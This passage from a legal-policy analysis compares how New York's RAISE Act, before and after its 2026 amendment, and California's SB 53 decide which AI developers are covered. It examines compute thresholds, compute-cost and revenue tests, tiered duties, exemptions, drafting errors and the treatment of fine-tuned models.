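The act's duties take staff and money, which is one reason to want the threshold to rise. A company that can put $100 million worth of computing into one model can probably afford to write a safety protocol and keep records of its tests. The Center for AI Safety saw the act's limits as a way to focus the burden on "the handful of firms capable of creating catastrophic harms". New York's cost test, like the one in SB 1047, would have kept that group from growing just because computing became cheaper.

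A rising threshold also deals with one way a fixed number goes out of date. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) pointed out in its comments to the California working group that governments may eventually become confident that today's frontier systems no longer need special attention, and will want to remove the obligations attached to them. The cost test would have removed those obligations automatically for new models of a given size as the threshold rose.

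Like SB 1047's, New York's cost test would have exempted models on the basis of price alone. Suppose one company trains a model with 1.05 × 10^26 operations in 2025 for $147 million, and a rival uses the same number of operations in 2027 for $97 million. The rival's model is probably more capable because it draws on two more years of research, yet only the older one is a frontier model. A legislature might reasonably accept this if experience had shown such models to be harmless, but the test would have exempted the newer model even if experience had shown otherwise.

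Compute cost also tracks a developer's resources less closely than it seems to. A laboratory that spent $500 million on staff, $300 million on experiments and failed runs, and $95 million on the final run could clearly afford to comply, but it would not have been a large developer. The June wording excluded most of a laboratory's research computing, which made compute cost easier to calculate but a poorer measure of the laboratory's wealth.

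According to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*, Jack Clark of Anthropic thought some key definitions were too broad or unclear and that the bill posed "a real risk to smaller companies". The text partly supports the complaint about clarity, since "final training run" has at least two plausible meanings and the act did not say which prices to average. The risk to smaller companies is harder to see in the main cost test because, leaving aside distillation and purchased models, a company could become a large developer only by training a model with more than $100 million worth of compute. Some companies that do this may be much smaller than Google, but they are not small businesses in the usual sense.

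A more serious problem is that outsiders could not have checked the result. Someone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate the number of operations with the formula given earlier. To work out the cost, they also need to know which chips the developer used, how efficiently it used them, when training began and which run was the final one. Developers seldom publish all of this. An outsider who knows only that a developer completed 10^26 operations on H100s could estimate the cost at $84 million, assuming 50 per cent utilisation and a price of $1.50 per chip-hour, or at $281 million, assuming 30 per cent and $3. The developer would be outside the act on the first estimate and well inside it on the second.

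The attorney general would have been little better placed to check whether a company met the cost test. The June version let that office see a large developer's safety protocol on request and required large developers to keep records of their safety tests, but it did not require anyone to record the cost calculation. A company that decided it was below the threshold had no duties under the act, so the state would first have had to suspect that the company was wrong and then prove it from the company's own records. The California working group had warned about this danger of self-assessment. In 2026 the legislature replaced the cost test with one based on revenue, which companies already calculate for their accounts.

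## California's SB 53: a compute test and a revenue test

California had adopted a revenue test in SB 53 the previous September. The definitions are in section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which AGORA reproduces. A company whose foundation model qualifies as a frontier model is normally a frontier developer, and its revenue determines whether it is a large frontier developer.

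### From foundation model to frontier developer

Under SB 53, an AI model is a foundation model if its training data are broad, its design is meant for general rather than specialised output, and developers can adapt it to many different tasks. Large language models clearly meet all three conditions. A model must meet all of them, so a specialised system falls outside the act however much compute was used to train it. A weather-forecasting model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations on atmospheric measurements would fail at least the last two conditions. A model trained only on DNA sequences would probably fail too, although the federal order had set a lower compute threshold for such models than for others.

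SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, so SB 53 avoids the uncertainty that the phrase "final training run" created in New York. Commentators disagree about whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must count the compute the original developer used.

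A frontier developer is a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A company that begins a training run planned at 2 × 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer from the first day. If a company plans a run of 8 × 10^25 operations and decides halfway through to extend it to 1.2 × 10^26, it seems to become a frontier developer when it makes that decision. A company that plans a large run but abandons it at 3 × 10^25 has not used enough compute and no longer intends to, so it presumably stops being a frontier developer.

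A company that completes a frontier model stays a frontier developer indefinitely, because the definition has no time limit. But most of its duties concern its frontier models, so they don't apply to a small model it trains later.

### The revenue test

A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, "together with its affiliates", had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The act doesn't limit this figure to sales in California. Gross revenue is income before costs, so a company can meet the test while losing billions. Money from investors is not revenue, so a laboratory that raises $5 billion and sells $40 million of subscriptions is far below the threshold.

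The calendar-year rule matters most for fast-growing companies. AI companies often publicise annualised revenue, which is typically the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. If a company's monthly sales rise evenly from $10 million in January to $65 million in December, it can truthfully advertise annualised revenue of $780 million. But its revenue for the calendar year is $450 million, so it is not a large frontier developer in the following year.

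A developer's affiliates are the people or companies that control it, are controlled by it, or share a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. A laboratory with $30 million in revenue is therefore a large frontier developer if its parent is a retailer with $2 billion. The act does not define control, so it is arguable whether an investor with a quarter of the shares and a board seat is an affiliate. It also sets no date for identifying affiliates. If a company with $3 billion in revenue buys a small laboratory in March, the natural reading is that the laboratory becomes a large frontier developer at once, because the two companies' combined revenue in the previous year was more than $500 million.

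The affiliate rule applies only to revenue. Nothing in the definitions adds together the compute that sister companies use on separate models.

### What each tier owes

| Duty | Frontier developer below the revenue threshold | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report when deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Basic facts about the model | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
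| Report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |
| Tell a suitable authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, and none about following its own framework |
| Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly review | No | Yes |
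| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on its internal use of models | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Refrain from silencing or punishing whistleblowers, and tell staff their rights | Yes | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns | No | Yes |

"Deploying" in SB 53 means making a model available to a third party. A company below the revenue threshold that trains a frontier model and keeps it for its own use therefore doesn't have to publish a report or send assessments to the state. A large developer that did the same would still need a framework and would have to send the state summaries of any risk assessments of that internal use.

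SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to provide an internal channel for whistleblowers. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) incorrectly lists this duty as applying to all frontier developers.

### Duties without a civil penalty

Section 22757.15 limits the act's civil penalties to "a large frontier developer", which can owe up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The law firm Goodwin (2025) also describes these suits as being against large frontier developers.

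A smaller frontier developer that released a model without the basic report, or hid a fatal incident, would break the law but owe no penalty under this section. The omission appears deliberate, because the section covers failures to report incidents, a duty both tiers share, but names only large developers. In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also described the penalties as applying only to large developers, without giving a reason.

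The Labor Code's whistleblower rules put some pressure on smaller companies. An employee responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents can report a violation to the attorney general. If the company retaliates, the employee can sue, and the court can issue an injunction and award lawyers' fees. But the lawsuit would remedy only the retaliation and not the missing report, and a young company may have only one or two employees whom the rules protect. SB 53 leaves the company's duties under other laws in place, so the state might be able to act under one of those.

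The revenue test therefore determines both whether the attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53 and how much a developer must disclose.

### Three companies

Suppose a start-up with no revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The start-up is a frontier developer from the first day of training. On the cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example, the run takes about 58 days, and the model passes 10^26 operations halfway through. The law is less clear about whether the model counts as a frontier model before then. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which suggests that an incident on day 20 does not yet involve one. But the definition of a frontier developer uses the same term for a model whose training has only begun, so the safer reading is that the duty to report incidents already applies.

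When the start-up releases the model, it must publish the basic report. It doesn't need a safety framework and faces no civil penalty under section 22757.15. It still has substantial resources. At the earlier estimate of $140 million for 10^26 operations, the compute for this one run would cost about $280 million at market prices.

Suppose a developer that already has a frontier model has revenue of $380 million in 2025 and $620 million in 2026, passing the $500 million threshold in October. The test uses the preceding calendar year's revenue, so the developer stays in the lower tier throughout 2026 and can release a model in December with only the basic report. It becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027. The act has no grace period, so the developer needs a framework in place that day and should start writing one in the autumn. If it releases another model in January, the report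 must include the risk summaries.

The developer stays in the upper tier for all of 2027, even if its sales collapse in February. If its 2027 revenue is $450 million, it returns to the lower tier on 1 January 2028.

A company with $10 billion in revenue has no duties under the act if its largest model used 5 × 10^25 operations, even if it trains ten such models. If it begins a run planned at 1.5 × 10^26 operations, it becomes both a frontier developer and a large frontier developer that day, because its revenue already exceeds $500 million.

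### How the tests changed during 2025

The revenue test was a late addition to SB 53. The text of 8 July 2025 had a single class of "large developer", meaning anyone who had trained or begun to train a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A week later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed the $100 million revenue threshold. According to the committee's July analysis, Anthropic had recently mentioned that sum in its own proposal for transparency rules. The analysis also quoted the California working group's conclusion that compute thresholds might work best as an "initial filter" to identify companies for closer scrutiny. SB 53 uses compute as its first filter and revenue as its second, but revenue measures a company's ability to comply and doesn't measure the danger of its models.

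The 5 September amendments raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and created the lower tier. The table shows the effect on three companies that have each trained a model above the compute threshold.

| Version | No revenue | $300 million in revenue | $2 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of 8 July | All duties | All duties | All duties |
| July committee amendments | None | All duties | All duties |
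| Amendments of 5 September | Basic duties | Basic duties | All duties |

The September amendments were therefore only partly a concession. Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million relieved the company with $300 million in revenue of most of its duties, but the amendments also gave the start-up some duties it would not have had under the July version. The committee explained that the two tiers allowed stricter rules for developers with more resources while keeping every frontier developer under some basic ones. It did not explain why the threshold was set at $500 million, but it described the September changes as a whole as a response to opponents' concerns. Those changes also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030.

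The September text also limited the main duties to models that themselves exceed 10^26 operations. In the July text, the compute test identified a developer, whose duties then extended to its foundation models generally. The developer had to explain in its safety protocol how it excluded any models that posed no material catastrophic risk. If a large developer followed its frontier model with a biology assistant trained with 10^25 operations, the July text would have required it to cover the assistant in its protocol or explain the exclusion, while the final law lets it leave the assistant out without explanation.

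The whistleblower rules still refer to foundation models, a remnant of the broader version. An employee of a frontier developer who reports a catastrophic risk from the biology assistant can be legally protected, even though the developer does not have to include that model in its framework. SB 53 also encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents with such models.

The third major change left the legislature as the only body that can change the thresholds. The July text would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027, provided that the new definition still applied to well-resourced developers at the frontier. If smaller companies or older kinds of model turned out to pose substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general would have had to send the legislature a plan, but could not have extended the act to them unilaterally. The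 September amendments removed both the attorney general's power and the duty to send a plan, and instead required the state's Department of Technology to make recommendations each year.

### What supporters and opponents argued

The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, argued in July with a coalition of other groups that companies were managing serious risks without any duty to tell the public how. They said a compute threshold of 10^26 operations would cover only companies spending "hundreds of millions or billions of dollars" on training, and that the bill would require little beyond what those companies already did voluntarily. Those figures are somewhat high for the threshold itself. On the earlier assumptions, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million on H100s and as little as $93 million on newer chips, although staff and failed experiments would add to this. The coalition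 also praised the attorney general's power to revise the definition, but that power was removed from the bill two months later.

Anthropic supported the September version even though it expected the rules to apply to it. It preferred federal regulation but thought AI was advancing too fast to wait for Congress. It argued that competition could tempt laboratories to cut back their safety programmes and disclosures, and that legal duties would stop rivals from gaining an advantage that way. It also approved of exemptions for smaller companies, partly because they were less likely to develop powerful models. That reason supports a compute test better than a revenue test, because a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations has already developed a powerful model, whatever its revenue.

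The trade association Chamber of Progress complained in July about "an arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold". The 8 July text of SB 53 had no such threshold, so the complaint fits SB 1047 better. The group argued that a cost test does not account for changing compute prices and can cover harmless systems while missing small, risky ones. It wanted thresholds based on capabilities and uses.

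The main objection came from the California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups, which jointly argued in July that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They said that a threshold based on computing operations ignored what a model could do and would soon be obsolete. They also warned against bringing back the cost of compute as a second test.

They kept this position in September and applied it to the revenue threshold, citing DeepSeek and the working group's warning against generic business measures. Their letter described the bill as covering models above 10^26 operations only if the developer had at least $500 million in revenue. This left out the lower tier, but it was nearly accurate for safety frameworks and accurate for civil penalties. A company with $600 million in revenue must publish a plan for managing the danger from its model, while a company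 with $400 million that trains an equally dangerous model doesn't have to.

The trade groups offered a less developed alternative, suggesting that the bill could anticipate national or international capability benchmarks. California would have had to wait for others to agree on these. A capability test also comes too late for duties that begin before a model is finished, as the working group had pointed out.

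They had more success on the attorney general's power. In July, they objected to giving an office without technical expertise unchecked authority over who had to comply. They also objected that the text allowed the attorney general to adopt regulations every year but did not require an annual review. The final version answers both objections by requiring the Department of Technology to carry out a review every year but giving it no power to change anything.

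### The yearly review

Section 22757.14 requires the department to send its first recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and new ones every year after. It must consider whether "frontier model" still describes models at the frontier, whether "frontier developer" describes developers at the frontier, and whether "large frontier developer" describes well-resourced ones. The Assembly committee expected that the department could propose criteria based on capabilities as well as new numerical thresholds.

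In doing so, the department must take account of

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, aligning with a federal definition where that suits the act's purposes;
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- how early a developer can tell, ideally before training, whether the act will apply to it;
- how simple that judgement is;
- whether outsiders can verify it.

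A developer can estimate its compute before training begins, but it may not know which revenue tier it will be in. Suppose a company with growing sales starts a six-month training run in September 2026 and plans to release the model in March 2027. The content of its report will depend on its full-year 2026 revenue, which it won't know until four months after training starts. Revenue is simpler to measure than compute because companies already calculate it, although affiliates can complicate the total. Outsiders can look up a listed company's revenue but often have to rely on press reports for a private company's, and compute is even harder to check.

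The review's purpose could justify either raising or lowering the compute threshold. As more developers train models with over 10^26 operations, a threshold meant to track the frontier should probably rise. But the committee noted that more efficient training may reduce the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The department's instructions for defining a frontier model refer to the frontier and not directly to danger, so they seem to support a higher number. The department must also consider scientific evidence and the act's purposes, however, so it could recommend a lower one. If it proposed 10^25, the European figure, and the legislature agreed, a company with $10 billion in revenue and a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would become a large frontier developer.

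The department can recommend changes to the definition but can't make them itself, and the act does not require the legislature to vote on its recommendations. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, wrongly describes the department as able to update the definition.

The California Department of Technology collected public comments through an online form and said it would review only those it received before 1 June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official list of reports owed to the legislature. The department does not appear to have published a draft or final report by late November 2026.

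Newsom released a separate set of proposals first, on 18 November 2026. He had commissioned them in September from experts including the AI researcher Gillian Hadfield and the former White House science adviser Alondra Nelson. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reported that they were meant to close a gap in federal oversight. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), under the proposals the state would set minimum standards for "all AI companies", require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and be able to order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency.

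These proposals mostly concern what companies must do, but they could also affect who is covered. Standards for all AI companies, taken literally, would apply to companies far below 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. If the legislature kept the present definitions and added testing during training, the clause on developers who have only begun a run would matter more, because it would help determine who had to test an unfinished model. At present, smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a report on a model until they release it.

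## New York's rewrite: from compute cost to revenue

When Governor Hochul took up the RAISE Act in December 2025, California had already enacted SB 53. She opened negotiations with a draft almost identical to that law and at first treated it as her best offer, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that she threatened to veto the bill if lawmakers rejected the draft.

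The two sides agreed on California's text with some additions. The bill's sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, kept their 72-hour deadline for incident reports. They also won a new oversight office and a requirement that developers describe "in detail" how they handle risks. In return, they gave up the compute-cost test and the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. With this agreement in place, Hochul signed the June 2025 version unchanged on 19 December.

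In her approval memorandum, Governor Hochul complained that the bill lacked "adequate specificity". *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) and *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) quote the passages listing the agreed changes. These changes included safety frameworks with standardised criteria, the 72-hour deadline and the new office. Another change would have let a developer explain the limits of its knowledge about an incident if an unrelated company had modified its model, but the text the legislature later passed has no such provision.

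The quoted passages mention neither revenue nor compute cost, even though replacing the compute cost test with a revenue test changed which developers had duties. Hochul therefore seems to have objected to the duties rather than the definitions. The definitions were also vague, but the rewrite resolved the unclear meaning of "final training run" only by dropping the cost test.

The agreement dates from 2025 and the amendment from 2026, so commentators writing in between had to describe a law that did not yet exist. On 2 January, National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) correctly reported that a $500 million revenue test was coming. It also predicted that the $100 million cost condition and the distillation rule would stay in the definition of a frontier model, but neither did. After the amendment, Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) wrongly listed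 a yearly outside audit and whistleblower protections among the provisions of the act Hochul first signed. Both came from an earlier draft, and the legislature removed them before passing the bill in June 2025.

### Eight days under the cost test

The June 2025 version was to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law on 19 December 2025. The New York State Senate's *Severability* (2025), the online statute book's entry for one section of the old article, carries the note "Effective March 19, 2026".

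The legislature finished the amendment before that date. Bores introduced the Assembly's bill, A9449, on 6 January (the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026)). BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) records the progress of the matching Senate bill:

- 28 January: the Senate passes S8828.
- 25 February: the Assembly substitutes S8828 for A9449.
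- 11 March: the Assembly passes S8828.
- 20 March: the legislature delivers the bill to Hochul.
- 27 March: Hochul signs it.

The bill reached the governor a day after the old act's start date. Going by these dates, the cost test was formally in force from 19 March until she signed the amendment on 27 March. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force (SB 6953B/AB 6453A)*, an entry in a tracker of technology laws, also lists 19 March as the date the original act took effect. The December agreement could not have prevented this, because only another statute can change a statute's start date.

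During those eight days, a large developer needed a published safety protocol to deploy a frontier model in New York. The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million from a company without one, but a lawsuit was very unlikely because both chambers had already voted to replace the whole article.

The late signature also left S8828 with an awkward clause. The bill moved the 2025 act's start date to 1 January 2027 with immediate effect, and its new definitions were to take effect on the same date as that act. The drafters evidently expected that the act would not yet be in effect, but by 27 March it had already taken effect once, so a very literal reader could argue that the new definitions applied straight away. The New York State Senate's statute database lists the new article as effective on 1 January 2027, which is surely what the legislature intended. Public.Law's *N.Y. General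 Business Law Section 1420*, a copy of the definitions checked on 14 November 2026, shows no change to them since April.

### The old and new texts compared

The comparison below uses the New York State Senate's text of the June 2025 version and its text of S8828.

| Point | June 2025 version | Amended act |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | Any AI model | Foundation models only |
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
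| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Not mentioned | Included in the total |
| Compute cost of the model | More than $100 million | No test |
| Distilled models | Covered if the original was a frontier model and the distilled one's compute cost exceeds $5 million | No separate rule |
| Developers with full duties | More than $100 million in total compute cost for frontier models | More than $500 million in revenue, with affiliates, in the preceding calendar year |
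| Other developers of frontier models | No duties | Basic duties |
| Buyer of all rights in a frontier model | Becomes the large developer | No rule |

The operations threshold is the only major part of the old test that survived. The amended act now expressly counts later training toward the total. The old phrase "trained using" could also be read to include later training, but a developer could have argued that it covered only the original run.

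The amended act defines a frontier model more narrowly in one respect and more broadly in another. Suppose a company trains a model that can only design proteins, using 1.5 × 10^26 operations at a compute cost of $210 million. The old text covered this model because the definition applied to any kind of AI model. The amended act probably doesn't, because the model is not adaptable to a wide range of tasks. But a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations now counts regardless of its compute cost.

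The lower tier is new to New York. Its reporting duties follow California's, except that the deadline for reporting incidents is shorter. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described the incident rules as applying to "both big and small models", which is misleading because developers in both tiers have models above the same compute threshold. The tiers differ by revenue.

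The amended act also dropped the rule on buyers. In the earlier example, a laboratory sold all its rights in a frontier model to a bank, which became the large developer. Under the amended act, the bank is not a frontier developer, because it has not trained a model. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that companies which only use, host or build on other developers' models fall outside the definition. The laboratory remains a frontier developer, but it no longer controls the model. If the laboratory has closed, it is possible that no one owes any duties for that model, even though the bank can still offer it to the public.

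### Four developers under both texts

Suppose four companies offer general-purpose models in New York. The first two train on H100 chips at an average published price of $2 an hour. At that price, 10^26 operations cost $140 million, as calculated earlier. The other two, a retailer and a small laboratory, use the newer chip from the same example. Its average published price is $3 an hour when the laboratory starts training and $1.50 when the retailer starts.

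| Developer | Training compute | Compute cost | Revenue in the preceding year | June 2025 version | Amended act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor-funded start-up | 2 × 10^26 | $280 million | $20 million | Full duties | Basic duties |
| Distillation company | Four models at 2 × 10^25 each | $28 million each | $3 billion | Full duties | None |
| Retailer | 2 × 10^26 | $93 million | $10 billion | None | Full duties |
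| Small laboratory | 1.05 × 10^26, a third of it in later reinforcement learning | $97 million | $50 million | None | Basic duties |

The start-up moves to the lower tier because money from investors is not revenue. It no longer needs a written plan for managing catastrophic risk or faces a civil penalty under the act's general penalty section, which, like California's, applies only to large frontier developers. California's whistleblower rules put at least some pressure on such developers, but the amended RAISE Act has no equivalent. According to MultiState, Bores's office thought New York's labour law already covered most of the same conduct.

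The amended act no longer covers the distillation company. The company trained its four models on the outputs of a rival's frontier model, so each of them was a frontier model under the old text, and their total compute cost of $112 million made the company a large developer. None of the four comes close to 10^26 operations, so the company's revenue doesn't matter under the amended act.

The retailer enters the upper tier. Its model used as many operations as the start-up's, but its calculated cost was below the old cost threshold because the published price of its chips was low when training started. The small laboratory enters the lower tier. Its original training run used only 7 × 10^25 operations, but reinforcement learning took the total past the compute threshold.

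A company with $10 billion in revenue and a model that cost $280 million to train would have full duties under both versions. That supports MultiState's view that both cover the most advanced developers. The choice of test matters for well-funded companies with few sales, companies that distil other developers' models, and companies that start training after published computing prices have fallen.

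### New York's exemptions

Section 1426 of the amended act exempts accredited colleges and universities "in New York state" to the extent that they engage in academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a public-private partnership for AI research, together with a related institute. Cooley points out that California's law has no comparable exemptions.

The old exemption covered accredited universities anywhere and any academic research. The new one is narrower on both points. A private university in Massachusetts that trained a frontier model for research and offered it to New Yorkers would now be a frontier developer. It could easily count as a large frontier developer, because gross revenue can include tuition and hospital income. A university in New York City could do the same research without any duties under the act.

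Even a New York university has to consider what its research is about. A computer science department that trains a model to study how such models learn is clearly doing research on AI models. If a chemistry department trains one as a tool for finding new materials, its research is arguably on the materials. A broader reading that counts both as research on AI models seems closer to what the legislature intended, but the question would not have come up under the old text.

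The exemption for Empire AI has no such limit. The consortium could train a model using more than 10^26 operations and release it to the public without any obligations under the act. But the exemption covers only the consortium and the institute, so a company that trained its own frontier model on Empire AI's chips would still be a frontier developer.

Both New York texts also apply only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. SB 53 has no such express limit, so a developer that kept its model entirely out of New York could have duties in California alone. MultiState suggests that New York's limit could help the RAISE Act survive a constitutional challenge claiming that it burdens interstate commerce.

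### An undefined term in section 1428

Section 1428 bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. Its penalty clause, however, applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term the act does not define, without the required statement. The penalty is $1,000 a day.

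The clause is best read as referring to a frontier model that belongs to a large frontier developer. It penalizes the lack of a disclosure "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers. MultiState's summary of the act uses "large" in the same way, for frontier models whose developers have more than $500 million in revenue.

Two other readings are possible but weaker. "Large" could refer to the size of the model, but the act sets no second size threshold above 10^26 operations. "Any person" could include a hospital that runs a large developer's model on its own servers, but the hospital has no statement to file, so it has not failed to file one. The new office could settle the matter by regulation.

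The penalty clause contains another drafting error. The main rule covers models developed, deployed or operated "in whole or in part" in New York, but the penalty clause includes only "in part". Taken literally, this would exempt a developer that did everything in New York from the daily penalty, which makes no sense in a New York law.

### The case for matching California

The industry group Tech:NYC welcomed the change. Its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) argued that aligning with California would reduce "patchwork policy" and make expectations clearer for companies working in several states. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* quotes a statement that similarly praised "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind.

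Without the amendment, the start-up would have had full duties in New York but only basic ones in California, while the retailer would have had full duties in California and none in New York. Each would have had to work out its revenue for California and the average published price of cloud computing for New York. Now a company can normally calculate its compute and revenue once to determine its status in both states.

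Replacing compute cost with revenue saves developers more work than it appears to, because the old cost calculation was the most uncertain part of New York's test. Davis Polk (2026) advises developers to reuse what they prepared for California, although New York's disclosure statement and shorter deadline for incident reports still require separate work.

### What New York gave up

According to City & State, the main argument against the change was that many AI developers raise millions or billions of dollars from investors but earn little or nothing. A cost test would have given them the same duties as established companies. It would also have covered developers in countries such as China, which generally have lower revenue.

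This argument is right about the upper tier but overlooks the lower one. An investor-funded laboratory with a model above 10^26 operations still has to publish a report and disclose incidents, but it no longer needs a safety framework or faces the threat of a penalty. That is a serious loss for a law about catastrophic risk, since a model can be just as dangerous when its developer has no customers. The point about Chinese companies is weaker than it seems, because the old text also required more than 10^26 operations unless a model was distilled. For a Chinese developer of smaller models, the removal of the distillation rule probably matters more than the switch to revenue.

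Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the amendment as narrowing the group of large developers. That is true for the start-up and the distillation company but not for the retailer, and more companies would have been in the retailer's position as computing became cheaper. New York gave up coverage of some companies that could be dangerous now in exchange for coverage that does not shrink as prices fall.

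The legislature could have kept more of both by imposing full duties on any frontier developer that met either the revenue test or a cost test. That would have covered the start-up and the retailer. But a company in California's lower tier could not then have assumed it was also in New York's lower tier, and the industry wanted that certainty.

The sponsors defended the compromise mainly by citing the duties they had added. Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said they had proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". The 72-hour deadline and the new office support their claim that New York requires more of developers than California does. These additions don't resolve the objection about coverage, since New York now uses the same test as California and exempts more institutions.

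The match could also be temporary. New York copied California's figures but did not tie its own to them, so a change to California's would not automatically change New York's. California's first review of its definitions is due by 1 January 2027, and New York's office will produce its first report, including any recommended changes to the act, in 2028.

Illinois has its own law, SB 315, signed in July 2026. New York and California match on whom they cover, but Illinois may differ, so a developer has to check the Illinois text separately for its compute threshold, its treatment of later training, any revenue test and its exemptions.

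## Models built on other models: fine-tuning and distillation

California and New York now add up training compute in the same way, so both leave it unclear how to treat a model that one company trained and another trained further. Such models are common. Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and other companies fine-tune them and offer the results as their own products. Many developers build on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*.

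The texts that AGORA and the New York State Senate publish use the same counting rule. A model's compute total includes the original training run and any later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", but neither text specifies who must have carried out the original run. Separately, a developer counts as a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, enough compute on the model to pass the threshold.

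### One model, two companies

Suppose firm A trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 operations. Firm B, which has no connection with A, downloads it and adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. B's version has taken 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train, but neither firm has used more than 10^26.

| How to read the two definitions | Is B's version a frontier model? | Is B a frontier developer? |
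|---|---|---|
| The model's total includes A's run, but B must have used the threshold amount itself | Yes | No |
| The model's total includes A's run, and B counts as having used all of it | Yes | Yes |
| Only B's own compute counts, for both the model and the company | No | No |

The wording favours treating B's version as a frontier model. The phrase "the developer applies" can only describe the later modifications, because nobody applies an original training run to a preceding model. The original run therefore seems to count no matter who carried it out.

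It is harder to argue that B is a frontier developer, because the definition depends on what "the person has used", and B has used only 2 × 10^25 operations. The best argument that B qualifies is that the definition refers to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the rule that adds in the original run's compute. But this cross-reference only sets how much compute is needed and which kinds count, and does not attribute one firm's compute to another.

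On the most natural reading, B's version is a frontier model but B is not a frontier developer. A isn't one either, because it used only 9 × 10^25 operations and did not apply B's modifications. A frontier model can therefore exist without a frontier developer, and then nobody has to publish a report on it or disclose incidents involving it.

If B is already a frontier developer because of another model, it still matters whether its version of A's model is a frontier model, because B must publish a report whenever it deploys a new one. If the compute from A's training run counts toward the total, B's version is a frontier model and requires a report. If only B's own compute counts, B can release its version without a report.

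Curl reads SB 53 more broadly, writing that it "seems to say" that a company must include the base model's compute. His example is Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively. If Airbnb fine-tuned a large enough version for customer service, it might technically be a frontier developer, and its revenue would then put it in the upper tier. Curl bases this on the definition of a frontier model and does not discuss the separate condition on what the developer itself has used. Airbnb would have a second defence, because a model tuned to answer customers' questions about bookings may no longer be "designed for generality of output", in which case it is not a foundation model.

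Curl also sees a problem if the base model's compute does not count, because companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI, which build applications on AI models, could then fine-tune open-weight models and offer capabilities near the frontier with little oversight. He would count the base model's compute along with the fine-tuning compute, but limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. He expected California's Department of Technology to make this change, but the department can only recommend it to the legislature.

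Including the base model's compute would also be difficult in practice. Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it used for Qwen, so regulators and companies that fine-tune it may not know whether the total exceeds 10^26 operations. The formula based on parameters and tokens gives an estimate if the original developer has published both, but it misses most of the compute used in reinforcement learning.

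Law firms and policy groups have mostly restated the counting rule without asking who must have done the original run. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) refers to later modifications "applied to the model", omitting the words "the developer". The Future of Privacy Forum and JD Supra's compliance guide *California SB 53* both describe the total as cumulative, and Davis Polk describes New York's rule similarly. A reader could take any of these summaries to include A's run in B's total, but none addresses that case. Davis Wright Tremaine says that companies building on other developers' models fall outside New York's definition, which supports the view that B is not a frontier developer.

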